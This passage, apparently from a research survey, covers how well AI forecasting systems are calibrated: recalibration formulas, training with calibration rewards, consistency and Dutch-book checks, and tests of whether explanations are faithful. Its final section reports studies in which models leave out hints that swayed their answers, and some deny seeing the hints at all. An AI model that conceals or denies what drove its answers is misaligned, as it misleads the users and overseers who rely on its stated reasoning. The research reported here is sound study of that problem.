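| Models | Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and others | OpenAI's o3 |
| Research before the forecast | None, direct prompt | News search |
| Forecasts examined | Mostly single ones | Averages of ten |
| Questions | Metaculus and Polymarket | ForecastBench |
| Error found | Overconfidence | Hedging |

The two studies also differ in the research step, and this difference probably matters most. Models that forecast without current news can be confident but out of date, as the AIA Forecaster's poor live score without search suggests. The age of the models is a less likely explanation, because o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 all came out within a few weeks of each other in spring 2025.

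The type of question could also contribute. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, and whether a share price will be higher in a month is close to a coin toss, so forecasters have few chances to be confidently wrong. Leakage can also look like hedging. If a hint moves forecasts of 50% halfway towards the outcome, they become 75% for events that happen and 25% for events that don't. Every event forecast at 75% then happens, which makes the forecaster look underconfident. Leakage checks by Alur and colleagues suggest that this effect was small in their case.

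A clean test would ask one model the same questions with and without search, both once and ten times, and find the best correction for each of the four combinations. Until someone does this, a customer can't assume that a system errs in a particular direction, and a developer who copies another system's correction may make their own system's errors worse.

### Correcting the number afterwards

The most common correction is logistic recalibration, also known as Platt scaling. It turns the stated probability $p$ into a corrected one, $q$:

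$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of the event. A developer chooses the slope $a$ and the shift $b$ so that the corrected probabilities fit earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known. If $b$ is zero, the formula raises the odds to the power $a$. A slope above 1 then corrects hedging by pushing probabilities away from 50%. For example, a slope of 1.5 raises the odds of a 70% forecast from 2.33 to 3.56, which gives about 78%. A slope below 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling probabilities towards 50%. A slope of 0.7 reduces the odds of a 95% forecast from 19 to 7.9, which gives about 89%.

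The shift $b$ corrects a bias towards "Yes" or "No". For a bot that leans towards "Yes", a shift of $b=-0.5$ with a slope of 1 turns a forecast of 50% into 38%. Changing the slope alone can't correct this bias, because it leaves a 50% forecast unchanged.

Recalibration improved Metaculus bots' scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, about five times the AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was only 0.005.

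Many bot makers also cap their forecasts, for example at 3% and 97%, which helps mainly under the logarithmic score. Suppose a bot gives 99% to 100 events, and three of them don't happen because the bot misread the question. Capping the forecasts at 95% would leave the Brier score unchanged at 0.0295, since 99% and 95% are equally far from the 97% of events that happened. The average logarithmic score (100 times the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened) would improve from −14.8 to −14.0.

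Caps remove information at the ends of the scale. A bot with a lower limit of 3% gives that same forecast for a one-in-a-hundred risk and a one-in-ten-thousand risk. This barely affects its tournament score, but it would make the bot useless to an insurer who needs to tell those risks apart.

### Why corrections fail on new questions

A correction relies on future forecasts being wrong in the same way as past ones. Alur and colleagues tested this on ForecastBench questions, where the average of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140. Fitting the slope on other questions from the same set improved the score to 0.1071. Fitting it on an older dataset gave about half the gain, with a score of 0.1104. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can fit any rising curve, improved the score to 0.1097 when fitted on the same set but only to 0.1134 when fitted on the older one. A flexible curve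 can fit peculiarities of one question set that don't carry over to another.

Dai and colleagues found a case where corrections did harm. They fitted the corrections on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, then tested them on later questions from those sites and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The table shows their results for Qwen3-32B, with their own method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, in the last row.

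| Forecasts | Brier score, Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

On Kalshi, both standard corrections made the forecasts worse. After Platt scaling, the forecasts scored no better than always predicting 50%.

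The most likely reason is a change in base rates. Qwen3-32B separated events that happened from those that didn't about equally well on both sets, with an AUROC of 0.66 on the first and 0.65 on Kalshi. But its forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 80% of the questions in the first set and only 61% on Kalshi. This suggests that one outcome, presumably "No", was much more common in the first set. Suppose events that a model puts at 50% happen 30% of the time in that set. The correction then lowers every 50% forecast to 30%. If such events happen half the time on another site, the original forecasts were right and the corrected ones are 20 points too low. A correction with a fixed slope and no shift, like the AIA Forecaster's, avoids this mistake, though its slope can still be wrong.

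Even a correction that works on average can't be used to identify which individual forecasts are wrong. A system may give 90% to one event after reading the official announcement and 90% to another because it confused two companies with similar names. Any formula that uses only the stated probability must give both the same corrected value. If 75% of the events given 90% happen, it lowers both forecasts to 75%, which makes the sound one worse and leaves the mistaken one far too high.

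Dai and colleagues trained their small model, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, on the outcomes of 7,824 resolved questions and the spread of human forecasts. It takes the question as input as well as the forecast, and outputs a mixture of five Beta distributions whose mean is the corrected forecast. Because it can adjust two forecasts of 90% differently, it can improve how forecasts are ranked. For Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742, or to 0.732 without the human forecasts.

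These improvements are small, and another of their tests suggests that much of the gain in Brier score comes from base rates. When the calibrator was given the question but no forecast, it had a Brier score of 0.140 and an AUROC of 0.650. Claude Sonnet 4's uncorrected forecasts had a worse Brier score, 0.146, and Llama 3.3 70B's had 0.157 with an AUROC of 0.655. So a tiny model that had learned how questions of each kind usually turn out could match or beat the Brier scores of much larger models that tried to forecast the event. The calibrator probably works partly by replacing some of the original forecast with a base rate. This is a good way to improve the score, but it gives a customer less of the system's own judgement about the event, and the change isn't explained in the system's written rationale.

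### Training with a penalty for misplaced confidence

Developers can instead change the reward, so that the model learns to state better numbers itself. Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and its confidence $c$ in that answer. With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (c-z)^2.$$

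The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence gives an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while stating 30% gives 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09.

It might seem that a model could do well by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. But that earns nothing. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right and an honest confidence, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the likeliest answer is always the best one. The logarithmic score doesn't have this property. With a chance of 30%, the honest report would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would be better. (For a yes-or-no forecast that consists only of a probability, this problem doesn't arise, because there is no separate answer to sabotage.)

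On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for right-or-wrong training, with slightly lower accuracy (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On the six other question sets, which were unfamiliar to the model, the ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46. That is a big improvement, but a gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy is still large, and seven times the gap on HotpotQA. A customer who saw only the HotpotQA result would expect much better calibration on unfamiliar questions than RLCR achieved. On mathematics, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

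*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* identifies a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration in this kind of training. Suppose two responses reach the right answer by the same reasoning, but one states a confidence of 95% and the other 20%. Under the formula above, they score 0.998 and 0.36. If a single reward applies to the whole response, training discourages the second response's sound reasoning along with its low confidence. The paper's own method, DCPO, avoids this by giving separate training signals to the words of the reasoning and the words that state the confidence, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it. DCPO improved calibration considerably while preserving reasoning performance. In the HotpotQA experiment, the conflict can't have reduced accuracy much, since RLCR lost less than one percentage point.

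In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten responses per question from three models before any such training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was high even for wrong answers. When they trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model's confidence was lower on average, but it was no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

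This happens because the training strengthens or weakens numbers that the model actually writes. If the model writes "30%" once in a thousand attempts, that number is hardly ever rewarded. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from a number is at most proportional to how often the model writes it. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

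Damani and colleagues did find that RLCR raised AUROC on HotpotQA, from 0.54 for the base model to 0.69. The two results may differ because Damani and colleagues started from a base model, while Wang and colleagues started from one that its developer had already trained to reason.

Wang and colleagues address this by teaching the model to state a wider range of confidence levels before the reward-based training. They have it answer each question 50 times and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 40% of the answers to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, which still averages 40%. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target. This improved both calibration and AUROC for all five training methods they tried, including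 RLCR and DCPO.

The method doesn't transfer directly to forecasting. Fifty attempts at a mathematics problem give 50 separate results, but 50 forecasts of one election are all scored against the same outcome, so their success rate is poor evidence of how likely the winner was to win.

### Training on resolved events

Forecasting models can be trained on news events whose outcomes are known. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, automatically turned news reports into forecasting questions and used them to train OpenForecaster-8B, starting from Qwen3-8B. To prevent leakage, they drew both the questions and the model's background reading from a stored collection of articles. The reward combined accuracy with the Brier score. They report that the model matched much larger commercial models and that its improved calibration carried over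 to other benchmarks.

Dai and colleagues tested OpenForecaster-8B on their own questions. On Metaculus and Polymarket, its Brier score was 0.157, compared with 0.185 for the original Qwen3-8B, and its ECE was 0.084, compared with 0.164. The training also improved discrimination, raising the AUROC from 0.633 to 0.663. However, applying the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator to the original model worked better than the training, with a Brier score of 0.137. The calibrator is Dai and colleagues' own method, and they had trained it on questions from the same two sites. On Kalshi, OpenForecaster-8B kept part of its advantage over the original model, with an ECE of 0.093 compared with 0.116.

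The gains from training on outcomes can also fail to carry over to other sets of questions. Turtel and colleagues produced Future-as-a-label-32B by training Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions from the news, with a logarithmic reward. Training improved ECE from 0.111 to 0.046 on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, but worsened it from 0.097 to 0.159 on Kalshi questions. The trained model's Brier score on Kalshi, 0.258, was worse than always saying 50%. Like a correction formula, a trained model can learn the base rates of its training questions.

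Outcomes are also a noisy training signal. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 90% gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The 90% forecast scores 0.04 worse on average, but the difference varies so much from event to event that it takes more than 80 events for the 0.04 to reach twice its standard error.

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, add that an outcome doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. They checked 150 forecasting runs on 30 live Polymarket questions for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported jumps in probability. Runs with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. Thirty questions are too few to show that the errors are harmless, but the result illustrates how easily outcome rewards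 can reinforce bad reasoning.

They therefore trained a model without using outcomes. Another language model graded each stage of the research on its search, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping, and gave −1 to any stage with a serious fault, such as an invented fact. The model being trained also had a tool for summarizing its findings before continuing.

| Version of the 35-billion-parameter model | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
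|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with the summary tool | – | 0.193 |
| Trained on example runs | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then trained on grades, first algorithm (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Then trained on grades, second algorithm (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |

These are Brier scores on live questions. The best version beat GPT-5.5 on both sets (0.184 and 0.205) but did not beat the human forecast on Polymarket (0.134). Most of the improvement on Polymarket came from the summary tool and the example runs, before grading began. With the second algorithm, grading added almost nothing there.

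Chai and colleagues report that the best version was right more often than GPT-5.5 when it gave confident forecasts. But their reward depends on whether another language model judges that the probability has a defensible basis, not on how often events given that probability happen. That model may be overconfident or hedge in the same way as the one it grades. If it accepts 90% as reasonable for events that happen 75% of the time, the forecaster would learn to make the same mistake and to argue for it more persuasively.

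## Consistency tests: checking forecasts before any outcome is known

It could take until 2040 to score FutureSearch's forecast about respiratory infections, and the company will probably have replaced the system long before then. A good record on questions that resolve within months doesn't show that the longer forecast is reliable, because corrections and training that work on one set of questions can fail on the next. Forecasts of a policy's effects, unprecedented events and progress in AI have the same problem.

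Some checks can find errors in forecasts before the outcome is known. If a system gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. If the condition isn't met, the forecast can't be scored. Astral Codex Ten, which talked with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea of a condition. The experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails top superforecasters on these questions. They are working on a benchmark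 that should measure this better in a few months.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone about cause and effect. Suppose the economy in 2026 is equally likely to be good or bad, and the Democrats win that year's election 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of still being bad in 2027, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The correct probability of a bad economy in 2027 is then about 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose, even though the election has no effect on the economy. The two forecasts differ because the Democrats are more likely to win when the economy is already bad.

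Adding the state of the economy in 2026 as a second condition removes the illusion. The forecasts are then 70% after a bad year and 20% after a good one, whoever wins. The experts suggested to Astral Codex Ten that AI systems could build causal forecasts in this way. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations. Asking people for a forecast for each one would be absurd, but an AI system would only need more computing. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method can only work if the forecaster includes the right conditions and its many forecasts are consistent with one another.

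Nobody can directly check a causal forecast about the real world, because history runs only once. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and continue playing. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a first version, in which models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast, for example, whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

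In two pilot experiments, Lee and colleagues switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score barely changed (0.165, compared with 0.169 without a condition). With the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, worse than always stating 50%. Lee and colleagues conclude that conditional wording alone doesn't explain the model's response. The score of 0.360 also suggests that the model forecast the altered game badly, but they present the pilots as demonstrations, not a full test.

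Forecasts in the game also got worse further ahead. Averaged over nine models, the Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns. In a related analysis of treasury forecasts, a model gave values that it thought the treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. At 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of the outcomes fell below those values.

Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, and a model's rank in the game correlates only moderately (0.43) with its rank on ForecastBench's data questions. But researchers could replay the same position hundreds of times and compare a single forecast of 70% with how often the event happens, which is impossible in the real world.

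### Decades ahead, and AI progress

Evidence on real forecasts over decades is thin. Astral Codex Ten identifies just one study of 25-year forecasts, and it covers only humans. The ideal experiment would remove all modern knowledge from an AI system and have it forecast what came next. Li and colleagues found in their backtest that telling a model to forget this knowledge doesn't remove it.

Astral Codex Ten writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. It counts among these failures their summer 2026 forecast that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year.

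Some experts think the missed forecasts need no special explanation. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, and AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a dozen misses may reflect one mistake about the general pace. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly, fails for AI. They think it may work better to reason from a big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models.

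Changing the prompt doesn't seem to help. The institute's experts say that if users tell an AI forecaster to adopt the view of people who expect fast progress, it gives higher estimates on all AI-related questions, regardless of what the view implies. A consistency test could expose this, because faster progress should lower some probabilities, such as the chance that a difficult benchmark will still be unsolved in 2028.

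### Betting against a forecaster

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces ten automatic checks. A language model writes sets of related questions, the forecaster answers each question separately, and a program tests whether the answers obey the laws of probability. The table shows six of the checks, with invented examples of violations.

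| Check | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 60% that a bill passes, 50% that it doesn't |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 60%, then 45% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 30% for winning by five points, 25% for winning by one |
| Conjunction | "A and B" is no likelier than either, and at least A + B − 100% | A 70%, B 60%, both 20% (the minimum is 30%) |
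| Conditional | A, times B given A, equals "A and B" | 50% and 40%, but 30% for both (it should be 20%) |
| Expected evidence | A equals the weighted average of A given B and A given not-B | B 50%, A 80% with B and 40% without, but 50% overall (it should be 60%) |

The last two can test conditional forecasts even if the condition never comes true.

Paleka and colleagues measure how bad a violation is by how much a bettor could earn from it without risk. Suppose the forecaster will buy a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to the probability it gives the event. If it gives 60% to an event and 50% to its negation, a bettor can sell it a ticket on each for a total of $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor keeps 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster's probabilities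 allow no Dutch book exactly when they are coherent, meaning they all fit a single probability distribution.

Paleka and colleagues use a slightly different betting rule. The bettor changes a stated probability from $p$ to $p'$ and earns $\ln(p'/p)$ if the event happens, or $\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$ if it doesn't. For an event at $p$ and its negation at $q$, the largest profit the bettor can guarantee is

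$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

With forecasts of 60% and 50%, the bettor changes the probabilities to about 55% and 45% and earns about 0.01 whatever the outcome. Paleka and colleagues made this their threshold, so a set of forecasts fails a check if the guaranteed profit is 0.01 or more. Small discrepancies give very little profit, only 0.0001 for forecasts of 50% and 51%. Discrepancies near the ends of the scale give more. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but the profit is about 0.057.

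OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 41% of the conditional checks on questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. For forecasts near 50%, a model fails the paraphrase check when its answers to two versions of the same question differ by at least about ten percentage points.

### How well inconsistency predicts errors

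Paleka and colleagues then compared the forecasters' inconsistency with their Brier scores on two sets of questions, one from forecasting sites and one they generated from news articles. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency predicts the Brier score perfectly.

| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
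| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 figure is the best of ten results from a small group of forecasters, so it probably overstates how well the conditional check works in general. On the news questions, forecasters that did worse on the negation check were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. The error rate on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the first set and 0.38 on the second. All ten consistency checks together were only somewhat more informative than that exam, which doesn't test forecasting. The checks help to rank models, but a customer can't use them to find out how accurate any one model is.

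### Contradictions in newer models

Recent models still give inconsistent forecasts. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a share's return the next day falling into a certain range. They calculated the profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities, which also measures how far the forecasts are from a coherent set. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the average profit was 0.002, meaning that no forecast had to move by more than about 0.2 percentage points to make the set coherent, compared with 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

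More coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But all the Brier scores lay between 0.197 and 0.216, while incoherence varied a hundredfold. Some models may also have learned the outcomes in training. The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, rather than one of the newest.

However, naming the company or adding a news headline made its forecasts less coherent, which matters for systems that work from news. Irrelevant remarks such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had the same effect, and some increased the incoherence about tenfold.

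Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, which no tournament could score in time. Incoherence was three to four times as high as in next-day forecasts, but no higher at ten years than at two. The long-range questions were also more complicated, so the higher incoherence may not be due to how far ahead they looked.

When GPT-OSS-120B got all 14 questions at once, nearly all the incoherence disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same with ForecastBench questions. With each question in a separate chat, in almost every case more than half of the tests revealed a contradiction. Asking the questions in one chat reduced the rate to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't keep a single picture of the world from one chat to the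 next.

That reading fits the results, but passing a consistency test within one chat proves little about a forecast. A model that has just written 60% for an event can subtract it from 100% and write 40% for the opposite, without knowing anything about either. Anyone testing a provider's system should therefore ask the related questions in separate sessions.

Two answers can also contradict each other by chance if a model's answers vary by several points from run to run. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short puzzles with exact answers, such as how likely a claim is to be true given its sources' track records. He used the rule behind the expected evidence check to compare each model's direct answer with the answer implied by its own breakdown of the problem. He asked some questions in three wordings to separate chance contradictions from lasting ones.

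Forecasts from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the models' own breakdowns by less than two percentage points on average. The gaps for GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were larger and had the same average size, but their causes differed. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would help reduce them. Many of Gemini's gaps persisted, so asking again wouldn't remove them.

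Potash also found that, within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But a customer can use the gap as a warning about a particular answer, which an average score can't provide. The gap doesn't show which of the two answers to believe. When Gemini's answers clashed, the breakdown was usually closer to the truth, whereas for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer had the smaller average error. Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent.

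### Making the forecasts agree

Removing contradictions is mathematically guaranteed to improve forecasts on average across the related questions. Replacing the earlier forecasts of 60% and 50% with 55% and 45% lowers the sum of their squared errors from 0.410 to 0.405 if the event happens, and from 0.610 to 0.605 if it doesn't. The gain is tiny, and it applies to the two forecasts combined. Someone who asked only about the event now has a forecast of 55% instead of 60%, which is worse if the event happens.

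Paleka and colleagues tried this kind of repair on GPT-4o-mini. The model became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that, on statements of fact, forcing a model's probabilities to agree raised its accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for pairs of a statement and its negation, but lowered it by 3.3 points for pairs of paraphrases.

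The best result so far comes from a method that uses the reasoning behind the forecasts as well as the forecasts themselves. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 news search and had it forecast ForecastBench questions along with related questions written by another model. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and reasoning for each group of related questions and revise them together.

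| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "must add up to 100%" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. Without the reasoning text, the trained model's gain shrank to 2.7%, so the text evidently held information that the numbers lacked. Dai and colleagues had found almost no such information, but they used a much smaller model that saw one question at a time. One drawback of the method is that readers can see an explanation only for the original forecasts, because Yuan and colleagues took the revised forecast from the probability of the word "yes".

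Accurate forecasts aren't necessarily consistent either. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on resolved events, violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks fell by 15% overall, but violations of the negation check rose by 46%.

### Asking again, and asking other models

Repeating a question is an even simpler check. The five WorldAtlas runs, for instance, varied widely, a clear sign that their average was unreliable. Most serious systems could show customers the spread of their own results, since *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the prize-winning bots of autumn 2025 combined several forecasts.

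A small spread between runs is less informative than a large one. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs to 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, but its answers to different questions still contradicted each other. Repeating a question exposes only the part of the error that changes from run to run, and a model that misunderstands a question may misunderstand it the same way every time.

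Different models might be expected to make different mistakes. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations between people are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If $n$ forecasters have errors of equal size with a correlation of $\rho$, and none leans to one side on average, the Brier score of their average forecast is

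$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

times that of a single one. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models improves the score by 15%, and averaging any number can't improve it by more than 23%. With a correlation of 0.2, three forecasters would improve it by 53%.

The comparison with people probably exaggerates how much the models share their mistakes. When a coin lands heads, everyone who said about 50% is wrong by about 50 points in the same direction. If two forecasters each miss a fair coin's true 50% chance by about 10 points, for unrelated reasons, the differences between their forecasts and the outcomes still have a correlation of about 0.96.

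Estimation questions with fixed answers avoid this problem because the correct answer doesn't depend on chance events after the forecast. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 between the errors of different small models on such questions, after limiting the influence of extreme cases. Errors were not noticeably more similar between models from the same family than between other models. The correlations could come from training on similar text or from questions that mislead everyone. Mistakes in the answer key seem to have played only a small part.

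*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, agreement between them may therefore become weaker evidence that they are right.

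Models can disagree without their errors being independent, as *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes. Forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% differ, but all are too high if such events happen 40% of the time. Mixing models still helps somewhat. On Metaculus questions from 2025, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best way to use five forecasts was to divide them among four models, including one with special training. AI forecasters that read the same articles and see the same market price are even less independent than their underlying models.

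### Consistent and wrong

If forecasts are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, and the size of the inconsistency sets a minimum for the error. For example, if the forecasts for an event and its negation add up to 110%, one of them must be off by five percentage points or more.

Consistency proves very little about accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks, though it fails the conditional check because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, and who is coherent whatever events one asks about.

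If developers train models to pass these checks, passing will mean even less. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training language models to be consistent, but add that developers must generally reward accuracy as well, or a model can settle on a trivial solution. Paleka and colleagues, who published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in or before 2028, raise the same worry and suggest an opponent that keeps inventing new checks. Such an opponent would make it harder to pass by memorizing the rules, but it still couldn't catch a forecaster whose mistaken view of the world is coherent.

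Forecasts of AI progress could fail in this way. A system passes every consistency check if it gives a 5% chance that AI will solve a Millennium Problem this year, a 95% chance that it won't, and suitably low chances for everything that would follow from success. Other systems trained on much the same text may well agree with it.

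## Experiments that change the evidence and compare the reasoning

A coherent forecast can still rest on a mistaken view of the world, and a reader who suspects this will likely turn to the written explanation. Its usefulness depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the forecast, or merely plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model can give a wrong answer and still accurately describe the bad reasoning behind it. It can also give a convincing argument that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

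Reading an explanation closely tests only whether it is plausible. To test whether it is faithful, researchers change something the model reads, then check whether its answer changes and whether its explanation reflects this. For example, suppose a forecaster reads five articles, gives an event a 70% chance and justifies this with a court ruling from one of them. If the forecast stays at 70% without that article, the ruling probably mattered less than the explanation suggests. If the forecast falls to 50% without an article that the explanation never mentioned, the explanation left out something important.

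Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests suit language models. The same prompt can produce different answers each time, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also rely on facts from its training, and removing an article doesn't test their influence. If two articles cover the same ruling, removing either one may change nothing even though the forecast depends on the ruling. The tests can still work, but the experimenter needs to run them many times and compare each shift in the forecast with the shifts that occur when nothing relevant has changed.

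### Hints and interrupted reasoning

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted hints in exam-style questions, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The hints changed the models' answers but didn't appear in the written reasoning (recounted in Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026).

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's reasoning itself. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6% and picked 4.67% from a list of options that didn't include 6%. Its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

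They also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. On algebra problems, writing out the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model would usually have given the same answer without it. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning.

Later experiments used models trained to reason at length before answering. Young reports that Chen and colleagues tested two such models in 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale,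 and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. These percentages are rough, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Using a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of final answers. Customers of AI forecasters usually receive a rationale rather than the full trace, so they would miss most of these admissions. Young suggests that models recognize a hint's influence and systematically suppress mention of it. The final answers may instead omit the hint because they are short summaries, but the customer is uninformed either way. Brevity is a weaker explanation for the cases that *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites, in which models denied seeing any hint in a question while using it.

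Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They gave three small models hints and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the reasoning behind changed answers didn't mention the hint. But some of the same reasoning passed other tests. When they replaced it with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many setups and in up to 60% in one. The models had evidently used that reasoning, even though it left out the hint.

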